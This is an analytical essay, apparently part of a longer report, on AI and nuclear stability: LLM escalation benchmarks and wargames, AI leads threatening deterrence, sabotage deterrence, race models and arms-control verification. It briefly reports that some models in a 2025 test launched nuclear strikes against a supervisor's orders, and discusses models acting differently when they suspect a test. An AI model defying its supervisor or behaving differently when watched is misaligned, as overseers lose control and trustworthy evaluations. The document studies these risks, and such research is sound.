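Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), a team from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested models in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* without giving them a score to win. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control, stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons, and whether to build them. The team varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences to raise the pressure in the escalation scenarios. It gave each version five times to each of eight American and Chinese models, with the answer choices in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

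In one version of a scenario, Chinese conventional strikes have destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal. The model can recommend not escalating, or it can recommend threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. In the example Jensen and colleagues print, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommends a nuclear threat.

In the escalation scenarios, the models rarely chose to use nuclear weapons. Gemini did so most often, in 1.9 percent of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models made nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 percent of responses depending on the model. Claude was among the least forceful models in these scenarios, but it rejected arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven. The models advised against building nuclear weapons in nearly every response.

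The models often gave inconsistent answers to the same prompt. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of escalation prompts, and on 24 percent (42 percent for DeepSeek) some runs chose a nuclear option and others did not. If a model recommends a nuclear option in two runs out of five, two officers who ask it the same question separately have a 48 percent chance of getting conflicting advice (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

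The models' choices depended more on which country they were advising than on the added sentences about threats to survival and nuclear strikes. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. The added sentences raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between countries bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons earlier than others. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the responses advising China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

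Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what a good adviser might suggest, such as a private message to the adversary or a request for more information. When the team added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19 percent of the time. Most of the alternatives they proposed were close to a listed option, often with conditions attached.

### Earlier tests and newer models

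*Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulation in which five models made decisions for fictional nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. It also describes a 2025 test of 12 later models, including GPT-4o and o1, that had similar results. Some of these models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

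Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a wargame about a US-China crisis. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen and colleagues say only that models can be more aggressive, and they note that the game had no nuclear options. The study therefore allows a comparison with humans on conventional escalation but not on nuclear use.

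Differences between the tests make it hard to tell whether newer models are more or less dangerous. Rivera and colleagues' models rarely used nuclear weapons, Payne's did so in almost every game, and the benchmark's almost never did. GPT-5.2 was in both of the 2026 studies, so the models cannot explain all of the difference between those two. Part of the difference comes from counting games instead of decisions. Even a 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use per decision would lead to at least one use in about 45 percent of games with 31 independent decisions. Payne's rules probably account for much of the rest.

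A proper comparison of old and new models would have them play the same game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a separate wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. They say they don't know where the escalation comes from.

### Sensitivity to language and country names

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state on whether to strike a defenceless opponent. Five of the nine recommended a strike in nearly every version of the scenario, whatever the language. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended one 53 percent of the time in English and 13 percent in Japanese. In another experiment, telling a model to reason in Japanese cut launches from 93 to 37 percent, with the prompt still in English. When reasoning in Japanese, models brought up the moral cost and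 the millions of lives at stake, which had been deliberately left out of the prompt.

The same Gemini model chose nuclear use only 1.9 percent of the time in the benchmark. In Touchent's scenario, the opponent could not retaliate, so the only deterrent to a strike was concern for the people it would kill. A model's rate of nuclear use is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the model was told about the consequences.

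*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test published in November, found a similar sensitivity in a newer model. In its scenario, a missile battery in a crowded enemy district is about to kill 1,000 civilians, and destroying it would kill 1,000 people on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the people on the other side were American, 21 when they came from a fictional country and 27 when they were Chinese. That gap is too large to be chance, even in a small test. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not behave this way, so a result for one model may not hold for another from the same company.

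### Fictional stakes and missing humans

Tong Zhao, quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026), suggests that models may not understand stakes as people do. Models may also treat a simulation as a game. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 wrote about "endgame logic" and called territory "the only victory metric", language that suits a game better than a discussion of nuclear war.

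A model that treats a simulated crisis as a likely test might escalate more freely because nobody will die, or hold back because its developers may be watching. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues report how often their models treated the crisis as a test, so their results could overstate or understate how readily the models would escalate in a real one. Researchers could check by placing the same decision in realistic staff work, such as a long intelligence file, and seeing whether the model's recommendation changes.

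Payne's tournament had no human players, so it cannot support the New York Post's report that AI models were more willing than humans to start a nuclear war, a statement AI Frontiers called accurate. No leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but Payne notes that there have been few serious crises and that people may have been lucky. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison either. They recommend giving experts the same scenarios, though experts answering a questionnaire would not face real stakes either.

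In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between models provide data about how models behave but very little about how people would. They are not surprised that models escalate, given the texts they are trained on. The best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a limited nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and discuss their doubts in private, where no model can learn from them. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different texts.

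Panda and Reddie would still use models to write scenarios, analyse notes after a game and help human players think through what an adversary might do. The last use could be risky if models have learned to exaggerate resolve, because an overly aggressive simulated adversary could make a first strike look worthwhile.

RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI simulation is useful for mapping possible routes to escalation, perhaps across millions of scenarios, rather than predicting which one will happen. This could help planners notice a route they had missed. But a million games played by one model would all share its biases, so they could not show how likely any route was. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out that a language model may decide both what a player attempts and whether it works, so its mistakes become facts in the simulated world. He argues that such games should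 not inform policy without a safety case that others can audit, and that for now they should be used to find weaknesses in the models.

### How worrying the results are

The most worrying interpretation is that a model can look safe in ordinary testing and become dangerous under a deadline. An evaluator who had seen only GPT-5.2's games without deadlines would have judged it too passive. If staff used the model to prepare a president's options during a missile attack, the time pressure could make its advice more extreme just when good advice mattered most.

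The most reassuring reading is that models rarely recommend nuclear use unless the rules reward it or the prompt removes the reasons against it. In 21 games that favoured escalation, only one model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. Officers and leaders would also decide whether to act on a model's recommendation, although automation bias makes them a less reliable check than they may seem.

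The reassuring reading is stronger on how often models would recommend a nuclear strike, because Payne's high rate depends so much on his rules. But there is a case for caution even if models are no more warlike than people, because several independent tests found that their advice can change with the deadline, the language, the country's name or simply another run. A staff that used a model anyway could ask each question several times in different wordings and report the disagreements along with the answers. Researchers could measure the model's influence on people by giving its advice to some teams of officers but not others, then comparing what the teams recommend.

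## What a large lead in AI could change

Submarines, decoys and mobile launchers protect a state only if it can adapt about as fast as its rival's sensors and weapons improve. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the outcome depends on how fast AI progress turns into military advantage compared with how fast threatened states respond. If the advantage comes faster than the response, a state's weapons may be exposed for months or years before it can protect them. This could happen if AI suddenly improves very quickly or if a government is slow to react.

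The threatened state may not know that it needs to react. If American software became much better at interpreting the satellite images and radio signals that the United States already collects, China would see nothing new. By contrast, China would notice if the United States began putting thousands of interceptors into orbit, and it would have time to respond while the United States built them.

Nuclear forces change slowly. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) points out that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Planners could manage these delays while science advanced at a fairly predictable pace, but AI has made the pace much harder to predict. At the rate of progress up to 2016, researchers would have needed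 until the 2070s to predict protein structures as accurately as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold did a few years later.

But slow construction also holds back the attacker. A state that wants to disarm a rival has to build satellites, drones and interceptors, while the rival can much more quickly put netting over roads, deploy decoys and send more submarines to sea. The slow replacement of nuclear forces therefore matters most if the threat comes from software alone and the defender cannot counter it by quickly changing how its forces operate.

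### Pimpale's argument for a disarming strike

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible. The argument has four premises:

1. By the mid-2030s, AI can do most of the engineering work needed to develop and produce military hardware.
2. This cuts the leading state's costs about tenfold, while its rivals' costs stay the same.
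3. The leader can then afford the satellites, underwater drones and interceptors for a disarming strike, all at the same time.
4. The lagging state cannot build countermeasures quickly or cheaply enough to keep up.

If all four hold, the leader could disarm its rival without serious retaliation, and might get what it wants just by threatening to. Pimpale thinks only the United States and China could attempt this.

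**Engineering work.** AI is already good at software, and Pimpale expects electrical and mechanical design to follow. But hardware also has to be built and tested. A ten-year programme might consist of eight years of design, analysis and paperwork and two years of building and testing. If AI made the first part 20 times faster, the programme would take 2.4 years, but however fast the AI, it could not take less time than the building and testing. In a longer version of the argument, Pimpale accepts that experiments would eventually become the bottleneck. AI might replace some tests with simulations, but engineers often discover problems with a motor only by firing it. A motor problem delayed the new American ground-based interceptor by 18 months.

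**Costs.** The tenfold figure rests partly on the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Pimpale reports that they spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 percent on overheads such as finance and legal work, and the remaining 31 to 51 percent on making and launching their products. If AI did all the research, development and office work for free, costs would therefore fall only two- to threefold. A tenfold fall would also require production costs to drop by 68 to 80 percent.

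Pimpale answers that engineering work also accounts for much of the price of bought-in components. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, though its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. But the gap is partly due to manufacturers making so few of them, and mass production would spread the development cost over more units with or without AI. If an orbital interceptor cost $10 billion to develop, building 100,000 of them would bring the development cost down to $100,000 each. The Congressional Budget Office puts the price of one interceptor at $22 million, so nearly all the savings would have to come from materials, factories and launches.

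Whether a superpower could afford 100,000 interceptors depends heavily on how far their cost falls. At $22 million each, with a five-year lifetime, they would cost $440 billion a year. A tenfold fall would cut that to $44 billion, which a superpower could afford. A threefold fall would leave it at about $147 billion, a very large share of any defence budget.

Pimpale would look for submarines with radar satellites, lasers and underwater drones, but making these cheaper would not remove their physical limits. AI might instead discover a new method. Generous and colleagues estimate that a team of human experts might spend a million dollars on one promising but unlikely idea, whereas AI agents could generate and test a thousand such ideas for a few hundred dollars. They think this works best on problems whose solutions are easy to check, including identifying underwater vehicles. Testing an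 idea against old sonar recordings is easy, but it would be much harder to confirm that the method finds every Russian submarine on patrol.

The attacker could make its task easier by striking without warning in peacetime, when mobile launchers are in their garrisons and most missile submarines are in port. Pimpale considers this the most feasible version, because the attacker would then have to search for only a few submarines. But such an attack depends on secrecy, and a huge constellation of interceptors is impossible to hide. A rival that saw it going up could keep more of its launchers and submarines on the move. The attacker might disguise the constellation as something else, but a single spy could ruin the plan. The attacker might also have to disarm several states at once, since an attack on the United States, for example, could bring Britain and France into the war.

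Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead would need two to five years to build what it needs. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If the gap stayed that size, China would have AI as good as America's original model seven months into the build-up, leaving 17 to 53 months to go. But Pimpale expects the gap to grow once AI does more of the work of improving itself and governments stop researchers from carrying secrets between laboratories.

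In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that very advanced AI might dominate today's AI, but doubt that it would dominate a rival only one step behind. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches the best humans at every kind of mental work.) They also argue that AI companies cannot prevent a well-resourced state from stealing their models, so a state that is behind could catch up through theft. They are probably right about a lead of a few months at the present pace. Their argument is less reassuring if AI research speeds up so much that a few months bring years' worth of progress.

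The lagging state can also protect its weapons without good AI. James Fearon, a political scientist, points out in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that no AI can predict a coin flip without detailed information about the coin's motion. If a launcher's crew draws lots each night among 20 shelters, software with a record of all its past movements still has only a 5 percent chance of picking the right one. To do better, the attacker has to see the launcher move. Fearon adds that a state facing perfect missile defences could instead smuggle nuclear weapons into the attacker's country, which would be frightening but might preserve deterrence.

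### Certainty without a rehearsal

Even if all four premises held, the attacker could not rehearse the strike. AI could run better simulations, but Fearon argues that it would be very hard to tell whether they were better or just misleading.

A little doubt about the simulation can greatly increase the prize needed to justify a strike. Suppose an AI estimates that a strike has a 99 percent chance of success. With the earlier figures of 1,000 for the damage from retaliation and 10 for the attacker's other losses, the prize would have to be worth only about 20. If the president sees a 20 percent chance that the simulation has left out something important, and thinks the strike would then have only a 50 percent chance of success, the overall chance falls to 89 percent and the prize would have to be worth about 132. Better AI does not remove this kind of doubt unless leaders have good reason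 to trust it on questions it has never been tested on.

Leaders might also hold back for moral or political reasons. Winter-Levy notes that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not think the public would tolerate it. Pimpale replies that accurate, low-yield warheads could reduce the death toll of a strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken that restraint.

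His argument makes a good case that a large lead in AI would make an arsenal easier to threaten. It makes a much weaker case that the leading country could find every submarine or that its leader could be persuaded the plan would work. The main uncertainty is whether AI will invent something that overcomes these objections, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely that is.

A large lead in AI could matter a lot even if it never threatened anyone's nuclear arsenal. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the leader could win more proxy wars, in which neither nuclear power has enough at stake to make a credible nuclear threat. If the United States fell behind, it might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea but could still deter an invasion of its own territory.

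### Fear of falling behind

A state that fears for its deterrent may build more weapons or prepare to launch on warning well before the danger is real. Pimpale expects it to target its rival's AI and chip industries too. Goldstein and Salib suggest that it might even build an automatic retaliation system that fires unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals. If each day's cancellation had a one-in-100,000 chance of failing to get through, the chance of an accidental launch within ten years would be about 3.6 percent.

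Even sensible precautions carry risks. Winter-Levy gives the example of mobile launchers that drive faster to avoid detection and so have more accidents. A state could therefore keep its ability to retaliate and still end up in more danger.

The most drastic response is to attack while the balance is still tolerable. Two governments can end up at war this way even though both would prefer a deal. Suppose states A and B are competing over territory and influence worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. Today each has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to either side, and both would rather split the 100 equally. But B expects A's lead in AI to cut B's chance of winning to 10 percent. War would then be worth 10 − 10 = 0 to B, and A could demand almost everything.

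A could promise to keep to the equal split, and would want B to believe it, since 50 is better than the 40 A would get from a war now. But nothing would force A to keep its promise once it was stronger, so B may prefer to fight now. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is more plausible if a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals.

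Nuclear weapons make such a war less attractive. If B counts a nuclear war as a loss of 1,000, fighting now is worse than giving up the whole 100 once the chance of nuclear war passes 4 percent. But if B expects that giving in would also mean losing its independence, and counts that as a further loss of 500, it would accept a risk of up to 54 percent. The danger therefore depends heavily on how bad leaders think life under a dominant rival would be. Winter-Levy thinks uncertainty about this favours restraint, because leaders know what a nuclear war would look like but have little idea what losing an AI race would mean.

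Leaders would also have to believe the shift was coming. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller stresses that this belief can lead to an attack even if it is false. Sarah Kreps thinks a long period of uncertainty is the main danger, so faster and more open progress might be safer. Miles Brundage argues that speed is dangerous too, because competitors cut corners on safety. Kreps may be right about uncertainty, but racing rivals have strong reasons to hide their progress, so faster development would not necessarily be more open.

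In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (AI far beyond human ability), Mazarr expects AI to advance through many small steps and at different rates in different fields, so there will be no single moment when a rival must act or be dominated. He says that, by most reports, Chinese experts do not see such a moment approaching. This is encouraging, but gradual progress can still produce a commitment problem if a state expects to get weaker every year.

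### Threats to sabotage AI projects

In 2025 AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Sabotage could range from secretly degrading an AI's training to destroying data centres.

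Wildeford and Delaney summarise the reasoning in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, taking the United States as the leader. Superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world, so China would rather risk war than let the United States build it first. The United States, in turn, would rather limit its AI development than fight China. Both sides would therefore hold back, much as fear of retaliation stops them from launching a nuclear attack.

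The comparison with nuclear deterrence has an important weakness. A nuclear state threatens to respond to an attack, which is usually easy to recognise, but under MAIM a state threatens to respond to research, and it is much harder to say when research has gone too far. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the proposal suggests drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, arguing that this would be noticeable and would probably take months to produce superintelligence. But AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and outsiders may find it hard to tell a laboratory where AI does 90 percent of the research from one where it does all of it.

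AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this kind of deterrence depends on watching a rival's progress, which is harder than its proponents admit. If one in ten large AI projects were a bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies flagged 80 percent of those bids but also 20 percent of the other projects, only about 31 percent of the flagged projects would be real bids. A government that sabotaged every flagged project would mostly be attacking ordinary research.

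China might also be unable to carry out the threat. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Cyber attacks are easier, but they may only delay a project. Wildeford and Delaney also note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyber attack. China might then decide that American dominance was less frightening than risking a war to prevent it.

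Supporters answer that the state seeking dominance is the aggressor. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* describes the threat of sabotage as self-defence against a rival seeking complete power. This argument may justify the threat without making it effective. Each side could believe that it was defending itself, as in Schelling's account of surprise attack.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage threats might at least give people more time to make AI safer. They expect this to work only temporarily, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. AI may also get good enough at repairing software to stop most cyber attacks. Missiles would then be the main remaining threat, and a state might fire them at the wrong data centre. They do not decide whether relying on sabotage threats would carry a higher risk of nuclear war than an unrestrained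 race. The answer probably depends on how well the two governments can see each other's work and how readily they talk.

### A race in which waiting offers no safety

Tan's model explains why fear of a disaster may fail to stop an AI race. Two states are each deciding whether to deploy AGI first. The leader pays a cost I and, with probability π, the AI works safely and is worth V. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D, whichever of them deployed it. If the winner takes everything, the leader can expect

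πV − (1 − π)D − I,

while the state that waits can expect −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

For example, if V is 100, π is 80 percent, D is 1,000 and I is 10, deploying first is worth 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and waiting while the rival deploys is worth −200. Each state therefore races towards a result it expects to be bad. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region". Doubling D lowers the value of deploying first to −330 and of waiting to −400, so racing is still better by 70.

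With the same numbers, a nuclear first strike would also be worth −130, but a state that held back could expect to stay at zero if its rival was deterred too. The threat of catastrophe can therefore prevent a nuclear attack but fail to prevent an AI race.

The result depends on assuming that the rival will deploy if you don't. If the chance that it will is r, waiting has an expected value of −200r, and deploying first is better only if r is above 65 percent. Convincing a rival that you will wait can therefore make waiting the better choice for both. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides can settle on restraint if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race starts, while his describes a race already under way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no such race had begun and that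 acting as if it had could start one.

A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's is under more pressure to deploy first. If it thinks its rival's AI has only a 70 percent chance of being safe, waiting is worth −300 instead of −200. Deploying first then looks better if the rival is more than 43 percent likely to deploy. The state most worried about a catastrophe could therefore be in the greatest hurry to deploy.

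Tan suggests giving the loser a share of the winnings. In the example, racing stops being worthwhile once the loser can expect about 44 percent of V. A state that keeps a secure second strike would probably have less to fear from losing, since the winner could not simply conquer it, so protecting nuclear forces might reduce the pressure to race. But an agreement to share the winnings has the same commitment problem as A's promise to B. The loser would have to trust the winner to hand over the share after the winner had become much stronger, unless the two states had arranged a way to enforce the agreement in advance.

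## Agreements and other restraints

Rivals can rely on each other's promises only if they can check them. New START, the main treaty that let the United States and Russia do this, took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. It counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry, which partly explains why SIPRI's figures for deployed warheads are higher. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. According to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026), the two largest arsenals now have no cap for the first time in more than half a century.

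Mamrov (2026), in *Gatilov*, reports that Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva accused the United States of ignoring Russian proposals. President Putin had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Perry World House says the main obstacles to an extension were Russia's war in Ukraine and American doubts about whether the US arsenal was large enough, given China's build-up. Lewis and Stein (2026), in the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. That period had passed by late September, when the Kremlin was complaining that talks should already have begun, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*.

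The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 commits most countries not to acquire nuclear weapons and the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Its review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. The treaty remains in force, but the failure shows how little its members can now agree on.

In November 2026 Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement set out no steps towards limits. Putin said it would not force anybody to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

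China has long rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. In his statement for the summit, Xi said that nuclear weapons should be "completely prohibited and thoroughly destroyed over time". He left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. The omission may be a small opening, but it is weak evidence of a new policy. Trump said that when he asks China to stop building, the Chinese ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons. Such a cut would leave the American stockpile at 1,700, still nearly three times China's.

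### What the old treaties counted

New START and its predecessors limited objects that satellites could photograph and inspectors could visit, such as silos, bombers and submarine launch tubes. Some cases were harder to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked identical from the outside but carried different warheads, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons.

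No instrument can show what a piece of software will do. Even if inspectors confirmed that each of 1,000 drones needs an operator's approval before it attacks, the owner could remove that requirement overnight with an update, and the drones would look the same. Limiting the number of copies of the software would not help either, because anyone with one copy can make more. Inspectors can count sensors and small drones, but they can learn little about their purpose from the count. A satellite that photographs crops can also be used to find missile launchers, and a drone that inspects power lines can carry a grenade. Researchers are learning to examine the inner workings of AI models, but their methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

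The same paper, citing Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, adds that private companies lead AI development and that AI may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. Perry World House thinks such obstacles are real but often overstated. It argues that militaries take years to absorb new technology, so an agreement would have time to matter, and that commercial testing standards are partly public, so negotiators can refer to them without exposing secret programmes. The argument about slow adoption is stronger for drones and warning networks than for a language model that staff officers can start using the week it comes out.

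AI could also make some weapons easier to count. An inspector could count mobile launchers with the same software an attacker would use to find them, and would not need to know where each one is at every moment.

### Incidents and crisis calls

In their October 2025 proposals for SIPRI, Su and colleagues consider blanket bans on AI capabilities unlikely because states want the advantage they offer. They suggest regulating behaviour instead, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 agreement, that would give militaries a forum for sharing information about the machine-learning systems they deploy.

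Such an agreement could stop a government from mistaking a malfunction for a deliberate act. Navies would give up some secrecy about their autonomous craft and some freedom to harass each other. Each navy could check much of the other's conduct without inspectors, because it would see that conduct at sea.

A state can also claim a malfunction to excuse a deliberate attack. If a Chinese drone rammed an American destroyer, Beijing might report a software fault, but it would say the same if it had ordered the ramming. Its claim would be more convincing if it also recalled every drone of that type for a few days, because a recall would hinder a state planning further attacks. An incidents agreement could require such a recall.

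In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI risks. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council on "AI incidents". "SI" is short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither quotation defines an incident, and the two countries would need different people to handle a model that escapes from a laboratory than a drone that fires on a ship.

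The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). They were still negotiating it in mid-November, and disagreements within the American administration had slowed the talks, according to Tserkovny's *The US and China are preparing a memorandum to prevent military incidents* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post.

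Su and colleagues propose building on existing hotlines, such as the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, and think an AI hotline could be particularly useful to India and Pakistan. A hotline costs little and a test call shows whether it works, but nobody can check in advance whether the other side will answer in a crisis. China held one meeting on nuclear arms control with the United States in November 2023, then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. China might similarly refuse to use a crisis line when it is angry.

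Notifying other states before a launch can prevent some false alarms, but only if the notice reaches the people monitoring for missiles. In January 1995, Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile. Norway had told Moscow about the launch beforehand, but the message had not reached the crews. A modern system would have to pass such notices to the warning software as well as the officers.

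### Submarines, command systems and nuclear drones

Su and colleagues also propose rules of safe conduct for autonomous underwater craft, to prevent collisions and reduce the fear that drones are following missile submarines. The rules would build on a voluntary 2014 code for unplanned naval encounters, which China, France, Russia and the United States have joined. The United States would probably give up the most, because its attack submarines operate close to Russian and Chinese patrol areas.

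Shrinking a zone that foreign submarines may not enter makes it easier for other states to accept, but also easier for an attacker to search. A zone of 3 million km², the size of the bastion in Stefanick's example, would cover most of the South China Sea, which neither Washington nor China's neighbours would accept. The ten attack submarines in that example would need about 63 days to sweep it once, but only about six to sweep a zone a tenth of the size. The defender would also have to reveal something about its sensors to prove that an intruder had entered. A rule against ramming submarines or following them closely would not require a zone, but a crew could report a violation only if it noticed one.

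Separating nuclear from conventional command systems would make it less likely that an attack in a conventional war disables the sensors or communications that nuclear forces rely on. A state can do this without an agreement, for example by putting nuclear communications on their own satellites. It would have to pay for the extra equipment and would lose any protection it gets from an adversary's fear of hitting nuclear systems.

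The adversary would also have to know which satellites to avoid, and it could not easily check what traffic they carried. A government could therefore protect its satellites by falsely declaring that they all served nuclear forces. An accurate declaration, meanwhile, would give a target list to anyone planning a disarming strike. Separation is therefore most useful against an adversary that wants to keep a conventional war from turning nuclear.

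Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons as an early goal, since experts think no such weapon is in service yet. They add that the ban might have to cover every conventional platform that can also carry nuclear weapons, or states could evade it by calling their drones conventional. Russia would have to abandon or redesign its Poseidon underwater drone. Compliance would be easier to verify if the ban covered nuclear warheads on any uncrewed vehicle, whatever its level of autonomy, because inspectors could then check for radiation, as they did with the SS-25 missile, instead of examining software.

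### Testing warning software

Each nuclear-armed state benefits if its rivals' warning software raises fewer false alarms. Su and colleagues recommend shared safety and performance standards for AI in nuclear systems. Governments would give up little by adopting these standards, though meeting them could delay new software.

Exchanging the tests themselves would be risky, because a list of simulated attacks could reveal which attacks the software has never been tested against. Agreeing on methods would be safer. For example, governments could agree on how many tests a claim of 99 percent reliability requires, or agree that officers must see each sensor's reading before they see the software's conclusion.

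Neither side could inspect the other's warning centres to see whether it followed the standard. But governments would have less reason to cheat than they do with missile limits, because skipping the tests would make their own warnings less reliable. The greater danger is that they would skip tests to save time. States can also review their own systems without any agreement, and the European Leadership Network's *Nuclear and New Technologies* offers a self-assessment framework for doing so.

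### Caps on interceptors and satellites

In a joint statement in May 2026, Xi and Putin said that Golden Dome's interceptors on the ground and in space threatened strategic stability, according to GDN Online.

A cap on interceptors would matter most to a state that had already lost most of its arsenal. In the earlier example, only four or five of 50 surviving warheads got past 100 interceptors. With a cap of 44, the number of ground-based interceptors the United States has now, about 19 would get through. The cap would preserve more of the threat of retaliation, while the United States could still defend itself against a few North Korean missiles.

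The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a precedent for capping missile defenses. As amended in 1974, it allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 100 interceptors each, at a single site. The United States withdrew in 2002. Countries can count each other's interceptor silos by satellite, but it is much harder to tell whether an object in orbit is an interceptor, so a cap on space-based interceptors would probably require inspections before launch. Washington would have to give up much of Golden Dome, and would probably demand limits on Russian and Chinese missiles in return.

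Capping the number of imaging or radar satellites looks less promising. Private companies own many of them, and governments need satellites to check compliance with other agreements.

### Checking AI through its chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes building verification into the chips that run AI. Each powerful AI chip would have a second processor, housed in a tamper-resistant enclosure, that could prove what the chip had done and restrict what it could do. A state might use this to show that a data centre had not trained a model above an agreed size, without handing over the model. If it worked, it could ease fears that a rival would suddenly gain a lead in AI.

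Rivals would first have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each supply a processor, with the chip locking if their outputs differed. Inspectors would watch the factories, track the chips and take some apart. If they tested one chip in 1,000 and a cheat had altered 1,000 of them, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

That would help against large-scale cheating. But Aarne and Petrie accept that stealing a powerful model might take only one altered chip, which the sampling would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding. The scheme also focuses on the most powerful chips. Software that guides a drone or examines a radar image can run on much smaller ones, so the scheme would be better at checking large AI projects than weapons.

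### Why governments may refuse

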